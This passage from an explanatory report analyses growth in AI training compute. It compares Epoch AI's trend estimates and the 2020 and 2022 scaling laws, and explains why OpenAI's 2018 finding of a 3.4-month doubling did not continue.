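Epoch left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred fit because most of their compute went into simulated games. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would put AlphaGo Zero at about 2e23 FLOP. A more recent Epoch AI list, which runs to September 2025, puts it at 6.5e20 FLOP, about 300 times less. Leaving out the simulated games could explain the drop, but Epoch gives no reason on the page. At the lower figure, AlphaGo Zero is not an outlier, and whether to exclude it may no longer matter. Google's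 translation system GNMT had used ten times as much compute a year earlier.

### Which models count as frontier

Epoch's estimate of growth in frontier training compute changes little with the number of models counted as frontier. It found growth of 5.2x to 5.4x a year between 2010 and May 2024 for every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty.

The type of rule used to select models matters much more. When Epoch applied the 2022 paper's rule to its 2024 data, growth over the same period was 3.7x instead of 5.3x. That rule included any model whose log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. Epoch replaced it because outliers and low-compute models affected it too strongly. The earlier estimate of 2.3x for large-scale models also came from data that ended a year before GPT-4.

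The narrowest definition counts only the record holder, and its growth is very uneven. The growth rates below are calculated from some of the record-setting models on Epoch's list:

| Record holder | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN LM | September 2010 | 5.4e16 | n/a |
| SNM-skip | December 2014 | 3.0e20 | 7.8x |
| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6e21 | 5.5x |
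| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 2.9x |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 3.1x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 9.5x |

Over the whole period, the record for training compute grew 4.9x a year, in line with the fitted trends. But it rose by only about a third between September 2016 and August 2019, then grew about 36-fold in the next nine months. A pause of two or three years, or a single very large run, is therefore weak evidence that the underlying trend has changed.

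### Checking the trend against GPT-4

Epoch checked its rates by starting from GPT-3 and projecting forward to the two largest models known in May 2024, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. This is a retrodiction, a prediction of something that has already happened. In the table, the 4x and 5x rows are Epoch's own results, and the 3x and 7x rows extend the same calculation:

| Growth a year from GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP) | March 2023 (GPT-4) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
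|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7e24 | 1e25 |
| 4x | 1e25 | 4e25 |
| 5x | 3e25 | 8e25 |
| 7x | 7e25 | 3e26 |
| Epoch's estimate of actual compute | 2e25 | 5e25 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the 4x and 5x projections. This gives the projections only limited support, because Epoch derived the 4x and 5x rates from data that included both models. A real test would use rates derived from earlier data.

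Epoch also worked out what an analyst could have known in mid-2020. By then, training compute had grown 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models, so a forecaster could have defended any rate from 3x to 7x. The resulting range for GPT-4's compute spans a factor of about 11, and for Gemini Ultra's about 20. The actual figures are within those ranges, but ranges this wide would have been of little use for planning. A forecaster who used the frontier trend, the more obvious choice for predicting the largest models, would have overestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of three and Gemini Ultra's by a factor of five or six.

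### The current figure of 5x a year

Epoch AI's trends page, updated on 5 November 2026, states that training compute for frontier language models (those among the five largest at release) has grown 5x a year since 2020. A preliminary 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports a similar fit to 42 language models released in 2020 or later, which gave growth of 4.8x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. The fit accounted for 91% of the variation in compute (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 60% for the trend across all notable models.

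The 5x-a-year figure is best read as describing growth from 2020 to 2025, because the newest model in the fit is probably older than the date on the trends page. Epoch AI says there that the trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year that takes 5.7 years, so a line starting in January 2020 would end around September 2025. A line that continued to November 2026 would have risen about 60,000-fold. The difference matters because Epoch AI, in a September 2026 summary, still listed Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known run.

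This growth rate also describes a group of models, not the record for training compute. Early in 2020, a model could enter the top five with less than 2e22 FLOP, although the largest language model had used about 1.1e23. The record rose about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, or 4.2x a year. Estimates for the latest models are still changing. Epoch's list of notable models puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1e26 FLOP, more than three times the figure in Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP.

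Epoch's headline figure is that training compute for notable models of all kinds has grown 4.4x a year since 2010. The fit published below that figure, which covers 428 models, gives 4.7x, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. The difference is small enough to ignore over a year or two, but over a decade the higher rate produces almost twice as much growth.

Other publications repeat the 5x figure, which can make it look better established than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, gives about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models, but it plots Epoch's compute data.

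### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run can use more compute because the developer has more chips, runs them for longer or buys faster ones. To separate these causes, Epoch AI took 63 models released since 2018 that were in the top ten by training compute at release. It left out models fine-tuned from an existing one, then fitted an exponential trend to each factor:

| Factor | Growth a year | 80% interval | Share of compute growth |
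|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

The factors multiply, so Epoch calculated the shares from logarithms. If factor *i* grows by $g_i$ a year, its share is

$$s_i = \frac{\ln g_i}{\ln g_1 + \ln g_2 + \ln g_3}$$

Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly. The figures differ because Epoch calculated each rate from a different subset of models, since developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the length of the training run for others. For models with all three values, the product grew 4.3x a year, and the difference from the direct measurement was not statistically significant.

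Epoch AI also considered utilisation as a fourth factor. Among the 22 models with usable figures, it rose about 1.1x a year, which would account for 7% of the growth in compute, but the uncertainty interval included zero growth. Changing the group of models had little effect on the other results. The main difference was that the number of chips accounted for 48% of growth in the top five, instead of 40%, so the largest runs may depend more on bigger clusters.

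Training compute has grown much faster than hardware has improved, mainly because developers have paid for more chip-hours. Total chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run, grew about 2.6x a year and account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in compute. Faster chips account for about a quarter.

Epoch used each chip's peak speed for the number format in training, so the contribution of faster chips includes the switch to less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) estimates that lower precision cut the power needed for a given amount of compute about eightfold over ten years. More efficient hardware cut it a further 12-fold. Longer runs also lower the power a developer needs at any one moment, because they spread the same work over more time. As a result, the power required for frontier training runs has been doubling each year, while compute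 has grown about fourfold a year.

Separate data on computing clusters support the hardware part of the breakdown. The increases in chip count and chip speed together imply that the computing power behind frontier runs grew about 2.4x a year, and Epoch AI finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5x a year since 2019. xAI's Colossus cluster could repeat GPT-3's training, which took two weeks in 2020, in under two hours.

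Run length is harder to measure, and its growth depends on the sample. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x a year for the five largest language models since 2020, and 1.53x a year for the top ten since 2018. Developers cannot extend runs at this rate indefinitely, because a run that takes too long ties them to ageing chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x.

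## What did the scaling-law papers themselves project about compute?

The two best-known scaling-law papers do not forecast how much compute developers would use. The researchers estimated how well a language model would perform for a given amount of compute, and how best to divide that compute between a larger model and more training data. To get a date from either paper, an analyst has to assume how fast budgets will grow.

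### The 2020 law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss, a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute, the loss followed a power law:

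$$L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *C* is the minimum compute, in petaflop/s-days, needed to reach that loss. Training runs use about twice as much if developers process text in larger batches to save time.

Because the exponent is small, lowering the loss takes large increases in compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. The law has no time variable, so the annual drop in loss depends on how fast compute grows. The drop is about 8% if compute grows 5x a year, and about 11% at the 11.5x a year that OpenAI reported in 2018.

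Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and data. The best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of data as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

### Where the 2020 laws contradict each other

This advice leads to a contradiction, which Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. They had separately found that the lowest loss achievable with a fixed amount of text, $D$, falls as $D^{-0.095}$. If data grows only as $C^{0.27}$, this limit falls as about $C^{-0.026}$, while the loss predicted from compute falls about twice as fast, as $C^{-0.050}$. The compute law must therefore eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allows.

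Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6e23 FLOP, for a model with about a trillion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. They warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten either way. The result is sensitive to the constants used. The paper gives two slightly different formulas for the growth of data, and the crossing comes out at 1.1 × 10^4 petaflop/s-days with one and 1.1 × 10^5 with the other.

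Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP, which is 24 times the published crossing point, or 12 times if GPT-4 used twice the minimum compute. The estimate is so uncertain that GPT-4 could have fallen just short of the crossing point. Llama 3.1 405B more clearly passed it. That model used 3.8e25 FLOP, 44 times the crossing point, and would still be at about twice the crossing point if that point were ten times higher and the run used twice the minimum compute.

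Kaplan and colleagues didn't predict how much compute developers would use, so none of this refutes such a prediction. They expected their laws to break down at or before the crossing, but they put no limit on compute use. They also conjectured, apparently wrongly, that the crossing marks roughly where transformer language models have extracted all the reliable information in text and reached their best possible performance.

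The best evidence against the conjecture comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or about 2e21 FLOP on Epoch's estimate. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. If Epoch's estimate is roughly right, loss kept falling smoothly as compute rose from well below the crossing to well above it. However, this is OpenAI's own account, it covers loss on the company's internal code rather than on general text, and the curve included a constant for loss that no amount of compute can remove.

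In a second OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found the same contradiction in models trained on small images and tried to explain it. They concluded that at least one of three trends had to fail: loss against compute, loss against data, or the best model size for a given compute budget. They suspected that training becomes more efficient as models grow, until the compute curve bends to follow the data limit, but they left the question open. They also found that the best model size grew as roughly $C^{0.7}$ for images, video and mathematics as well as text, which made the 2020 split of compute between model size and data look more general than it later proved to be.

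### The 2022 revision

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that the third trend was wrong. The team trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that as compute increases, model size and training data should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and training tokens.

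Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for the difference. First, Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the weights are adjusted at each step, for every run. A schedule works best when it ends as training ends, so losses measured partway through a long one were too high, and training on less data looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues said this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Second, many of the 2020 models were very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the relationship between compute and the best model size bends slightly as models grow.

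*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) later attributed much of the gap to another cause, Kaplan's decision to leave embedding parameters out of the parameter count. These parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. In the first, they took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed the compute, varied the model size and looked for the lowest loss. In the third, they fitted one formula to all the runs:

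$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its penalty for size is 0.05 and its penalty for data is 0.25, so a larger model could have reduced the loss very little.

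The researchers tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. In 2021, forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early without a larger training run, so a forecaster tracking only compute would have missed the improvement.

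The new split also largely removes the 2020 contradiction. If data grows as $C^{0.5}$, Kaplan's data-imposed limit on loss falls as about $C^{-0.048}$, nearly as fast as the loss predicted from compute. The two curves then no longer cross at any realistic scale.

### The compute needed for a trillion parameters

The closest thing to a compute projection in either paper is Hoffmann's table of the compute needed to train models of various sizes optimally. The main table uses the first method, and an appendix gives results for the other two:

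| Model size | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters: compute | 1.27e26 FLOP | 1.59e26 FLOP | 5.65e26 FLOP |
| 1 trillion parameters: data | 21.2 trillion tokens | 26.5 trillion tokens | 94.1 trillion tokens |
| 10 trillion parameters: compute | 1.30e28 FLOP | 1.75e28 FLOP | 8.55e28 FLOP |
| 10 trillion parameters: data | 216 trillion tokens | 292 trillion tokens | 1,426 trillion tokens |

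The six-FLOP rule reproduces the first result for a trillion parameters:

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (2.12 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.27 \times 10^{26}$$

A model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, so it takes about 100 times the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the three sets of estimates as similar, and the differences had little practical importance in 2022, but they matter more now. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run, used 5e26 FLOP. That is four times what a trillion-parameter model needs under the first method, but slightly less than it needs under the third. The comparison is rough because Grok 4's total includes post-training, which the table leaves out. Under all three methods, a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters needs at least 26 times Grok 4's compute.

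The table has no dates. Its compute figures are also given as multiples of Gopher's, 221 for a trillion parameters and about 22,500 for 10 trillion, so it is easy to see how much a date depends on the growth rate an analyst adds:

| Assumed growth in compute | Years from Gopher (2021) to 1 trillion parameters | Years from Gopher to 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3x a year | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| 5x a year | 3.4 | 6.2 |
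| 11.5x a year | 2.2 | 4.1 |

All three rates come from published trends, but the date for a trillion parameters ranges from about 2024 to about 2028, depending on the rate. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote only that a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for anyone with less than 1e26 FLOP, and did not choose between rates.

### What developers built

Meta stayed close to the 2022 advice for Llama 3.1 405B. For the 3.8e25 FLOP Meta used, Hoffmann's first method gives about 550 billion parameters and the third about 290 billion, so Meta's 405 billion is between the two. The 2020 law gives roughly 10 trillion parameters and 0.6 trillion tokens, though this extends the law well past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

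Other developers trained much smaller models on far more data than either paper recommended. The table below gives compute according to the six-FLOP rule, and uses active parameters for Trinity Large:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2e23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 5.0e23 |
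| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 0.27 trillion | 0.5 | 8.6e23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9e23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8e25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7e24 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 1.3e24 |

Until 2022, parameter counts were a reasonable guide to compute because most large models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a model with twice the parameters took about twice the compute. Parameter counts stopped being a reasonable guide once developers started to vary the amount of training data. Qwen3-8B has less than a sixtieth of Megatron-Turing NLG's parameters but took twice as much compute to train.

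Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately go far beyond the ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run. Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.93 for a model with Qwen3-8B's size and amount of training data, against 1.94 for Chinchilla. By that formula, the smaller model needs almost three times the training compute to reach about the same loss, but uses roughly a ninth as much compute per token when run. This is only an illustration, since the two models used different data and the formula comes from runs with far fewer tokens per parameter. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites later studies that account for the cost of running a model, and others that examine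 how better data and very long training change the results.

The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model doesn't indicate how much compute it took to train. Hoffmann's table would give about 2e25 FLOP for Trinity Large's 400 billion parameters, 15 times what it took. Developers had passed a trillion parameters before the table existed, with two mixture-of-experts models from 2021 that Hoffmann and colleagues mention, Switch Transformer (1.7 trillion) and GLaM (1.2 trillion). So readers can't tell much about whether compute is on trend from a headline about the first model with 1 trillion or 10 trillion parameters, unless they also know the number of active parameters and the amount of data.

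### Have the laws held up?

The relationship between compute and loss has held up better than the advice on how to split compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares exponents across the literature. When researchers fit a simple power law with no constant, nearly all get an exponent of about 0.05, as Kaplan's team did. Hoffmann's formula implies an exponent of 0.154, but only for the part of the loss above its constant of 1.69. The two forms can agree closely over the range of existing data and still diverge far beyond it, because the simple power law falls towards zero and Hoffmann's formula levels off.

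The details of the 2022 fits have attracted more criticism. Using their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a very narrow range for about 400 runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) partly reconstructed the data and challenged the reported intervals, though their replication supported the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the second method when the loss curve is lopsided or the tested model sizes are not centred on the best one. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute. If that continues, a trillion-parameter model needs more compute than their main table shows.

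A more basic revision came from Meta in August 2026. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that Hoffmann's formula is wrong to treat the benefits of size and data as independent. In their experiments, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest. They added one exponent, *k*, to capture this:

$$L(N, D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

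With *k* = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. Videau and colleagues found values of *k* between 0.31 and 0.45 on two large sets of training runs. For the largest runs in their own set, which they had left out of the fit, the new formula reduced the average error in predicted loss from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other set, the equivalent error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, and on Hoffmann's original measurements the new formula did no better than the old one.

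The revision matters less to a developer who keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and only wants to predict the loss of a larger run. Videau and colleagues report that leading developers mostly work this way. For ratios near the optimum, they fitted a simple power law to each ratio separately and predicted the loss of the runs that used the most compute. The average error was 0.8%, compared with 3.5% for Hoffmann's formula and 0.9% for the new one.

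The choice of formula could greatly change how much compute a model of a given size needs. For one set of runs, the old and new formulas recommended ratios of tokens to parameters that differed about tenfold when extrapolated to ten times the compute of the largest run. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a tenfold change in the ratio changes the compute for a trillion-parameter model tenfold. It is also unclear whether the best ratio rises or falls as compute grows, because it fell on one set of runs and rose on the other. All the runs in the study used less than 1e23 FLOP, which is at most a five-thousandth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

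## Did the doubling every 3.4 months reported in 2018 continue?

No, compute in the largest training runs kept growing after 2017, but much more slowly. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, GPT-4 would have used about 4,300 times as much compute as Epoch estimates it did. OpenAI's chief technology officer forecast that the 3.4-month doubling would continue, but the company's 2018 post did not.

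### What OpenAI measured

The 15 systems in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) ran from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, from late 2017. The others included systems for translation, speech recognition and the video game Dota 2. Amodei and Hernandez needed enough published detail about a system to estimate its compute, but they set no cut-off, such as the ten largest models, so the choice involved some judgement.

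"AI and Compute" estimated training compute for most systems by counting the operations in the network. For the rest it used chip time, usually assuming 33% utilisation, and it used both methods whenever possible. For AlexNet, the operation count gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and chip time gave 0.0058, or about 5e17 FLOP. The gap was wider for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 candidate networks to find a good design, where the operation count gave 22 petaflop/s-days and chip time gave 31. The estimate for Google's translation system was rougher because the available chip time was for a smaller dataset than Google used in production, so the result was multiplied by 32. The paper aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

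AlphaGo Zero is at the top of that rise, but OpenAI plotted its training compute without stating a number. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts it at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6e23 FLOP. That is 320,000 to 345,000 times as much as AlexNet used, which fits OpenAI's claim of a more than 300,000-fold rise. Epoch's more recent list gives a much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5e20 FLOP, which would make the rise from AlexNet about 1,400-fold.

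### What OpenAI predicted

In the post, OpenAI wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but it did not forecast a compute level or an end date. It thought the trend could last "several more years" with enough economic incentive, because start-ups were designing chips for AI and researchers could combine ways of spreading work over many chips. The largest runs also used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI added that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, that physics would limit their efficiency, and that past trends could not show how long this one would last.

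Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a House committee in 2018, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", using only proven hardware, as quoted by Carey. Doubling every 3.4 months for five years would multiply compute about 205,000-fold. By mid-2023, the record for training compute had risen about 130-fold, from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4. According to Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Brockman also used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" (artificial general intelligence) was plausible. Garfinkel replied that people could easily read the same data the opposite way.

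In November 2019, OpenAI added an analysis of older systems and found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. It again said that it was very uncertain about the future but that nobody could be confident the fast trend would stop. The new chart included no system later than AlphaZero. If the 3.4-month trend had continued, the largest run by November 2019 would have been about 160 times larger than AlphaGo Zero's, but no run had come close to that size.

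### Extending the trend to GPT-4

AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 65 months later. That is time for 19.1 doublings, or growth of about 560,000-fold:

$$1.6 \times 10^{23} \times 2^{65/3.4} \approx 9 \times 10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the figure would have been about 4,000 times higher. Even if Epoch's estimate is 30 times too low, the trend implied more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-4 used. At that rate, a training run of GPT-4's size would have been due in October 2019.

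The size of the shortfall depends on where the projection starts, because AlphaGo Zero was far above the line that OpenAI fitted to all 15 systems. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the trendline at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out in May 2020. Extending the line back from that figure, with a doubling every 3.4 months, gives about 36 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, a fiftieth of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

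| Starting point for 3.4-month doubling | Implied compute, March 2023 | Multiple of GPT-4's compute | Shortfall, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 9e28 FLOP | 4,300 | 3.6 |
| Google's translation system, September 2016 | 5.5e28 FLOP | 2,600 | 3.4 |
| Trendline as given by Lohn and Musser, May 2020 | 1.8e27 FLOP | 80 | 1.9 |

The last row favors the trend, because it compares the largest model of 2023 with a line that ran well below the largest models of 2016 and 2017. Even so, the trend overestimates that model's compute by almost two orders of magnitude.

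The slowdown was apparent well before GPT-4. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added seven newer models to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling around ten times in the previous three years. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended around when OpenAI published it.

That was correct, but the near-standstill was no better a basis for forecasting. Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's finding as a doubling time of more than two years. Extending a two-year doubling from GPT-3 gives about 8e23 FLOP by March 2023, a twenty-fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

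### Why the fitted rate was so high

Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, and they tested why OpenAI's was so much shorter. They refitted their data over OpenAI's period, then over the years that followed:

| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months (9.5x a year) | 4.5 months (6.3x) | 5.7 months (4.3x) |
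| Regular-scale | 4.5 months (6.3x) | 4.2 months (7.2x) | 5.7 months (4.3x) |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 months (16x) | 8.7 months (2.6x) | 10.7 months (2.2x) |

With 31 models instead of 15, the doubling time for OpenAI's period was 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so the small sample was not the main problem. But even with 31 models, the 95% interval was 2.8 to 6.2 months, or growth of 3.8x to 19x a year. OpenAI gave no interval for its rate, but its fit used about half as many models and was probably at least as uncertain.

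The choice of period mattered much more. Growth across all models was slower over the whole period than in either part of it, which is possible because the two shorter trend lines don't meet. The line for 2012 to 2017 ends at about 1e21 FLOP, while the line for the later years starts at about 5e19, twenty times lower. A forecast that extended the earlier line would therefore have started too high and grown too fast.

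Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI found such fast growth because its data combined two kinds of system. The early points were ordinary research models, and the last few included flagship projects with far larger budgets. Among the ordinary models alone, compute doubled about every four and a half months before 2018 and at nearly the same rate afterwards. They prefer this explanation to a single trend that slowed, but they are not confident that the two groups are distinct.

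The 3.4-month figure depends less on AlphaGo Zero than is often assumed. Google's translation system, which came out 13 months before AlphaGo Zero, used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. The translation estimate includes the rough multiplier of 32, so it is weak evidence on its own, but AlphaGo Zero was clearly not the only system that implied rapid growth. AlphaGo Zero had more effect on the apparent growth in the following years, because GPT-3 used at most about twice as much compute two and a half years later.

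### Did growth really slow?

Some of the apparent slowdown comes from the choice of models, but compute growth for the largest models probably also slowed. In the fits by Sevilla and colleagues, the doubling time for large-scale models had a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.5 months before the end of 2017 and 5.4 to 14.6 months afterwards. These intervals don't overlap, although the earlier one is based on only seven models. When all models are included, the intervals for the two periods overlap widely, so there is little evidence that the field as a whole slowed.

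Epoch's list of record holders also shows growth slowing, without relying on AlphaGo Zero. The record grew 7.0x a year from September 2010 to September 2016, and 3.5x a year from then until GPT-4. Using a record-setting model as the dividing point exaggerates the slowdown somewhat, since a new record is often followed by a pause.

Growth most likely slowed because developers had used up the easiest way to scale, which was to put more existing chips on one job. According to OpenAI, most of the results it plotted from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Better methods for dividing the work then let developers use many more. AlexNet trained on two chips for five or six days, or about 11 chip-days. Neural Architecture Search used 800 chips for 28 days, or 22,400 chip-days, about 2,000 times as many, while each chip was only 2.7 times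 faster.

Developers could not easily achieve another 2,000-fold increase, because with runs of the same length it would have taken 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI offered a similar explanation for the slowdown it found around 2018, though without much confidence.

Budgets also stopped rising for a while. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar (which played the video game StarCraft II) in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The AlphaGo Zero figure uses public cloud prices, and Carey thought that the final run had cost Google only about $3 million internally. If so, spending was roughly flat rather than falling, but it would have had to grow many times larger to sustain the 3.4-month doubling.

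Sevilla and colleagues list other possible causes, including the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, and large models that companies never disclosed. The shortage cannot explain why the trend broke, because no training run in 2018 or 2019 was as large as the trend predicted, but it may have prolonged the pause.

### Carey's limit of 3.5 to 10 years

In July 2018, two months after OpenAI's post, Carey calculated when the trend would become unaffordable. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records as the figure OpenAI first published. At that rate, compute grew tenfold about every year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He made a small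 error in combining the two rates. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.28 years, which brings his dates forward by a few months.

He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the scale of the Manhattan Project. At those limits, the trend could last about 3.5 to 4.5 years for companies, until between early 2022 and early 2023, and 5 to 6 years for the government. If specialised chips made computing another 1,000 times cheaper, it could last 3 or 4 years longer. His overall range for how long the trend could last was therefore 3.5 to 10 years.

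Carey presented these dates as upper bounds and said the trend could stop sooner, so its early end does not contradict him. But the budget limits he calculated did not cause it. Developers fell below the trend while still spending a tiny fraction of what they could afford, which a calculation of maximum budgets could not have predicted. At the rate he calculated, the largest experiment would have cost between $220 million and $450 million by May 2020, but GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million.

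His essay also used a median estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain to calculate that running the simulation for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6e26 FLOP. On the trend, an AI experiment would use that much by about the start of 2022. Grok 4 came close in July 2025, about three and a half years later, with 5e26 FLOP. The delay was short despite the enormous gap in compute because a trend this fast covers several orders of magnitude in that time.

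### Lohn and Musser's cost dates

By January 2022, Lohn and Musser could see that the trend might already have broken. They estimated that a petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on Google's chips, assuming the chips ran at full speed. GPT-3 would then have cost $1.65 million. A model on the trendline at the end of 2021 would have needed more than a million petaflop/s-days and cost over $450 million. They extended that cost and compared it with some famously expensive projects:

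| Training cost on the trend would pass | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | n/a | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would barely have prolonged the trend. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. Doubling every two years would delay that to May 2027. When demand doubles every 3.4 months, halving the price delays any spending limit by only 3.4 months. By December 2025, one model on the trend would also have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and having ten times as many chips would have postponed that by only a year.

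Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would end within two to three years at the latest. They took GPT-3, which used less than a fifth of the compute the trendline implied, as a sign that the slowdown had begun. They were right about the slowdown but dated it too late. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which works out to a doubling every 4.8 months over nearly eight years.

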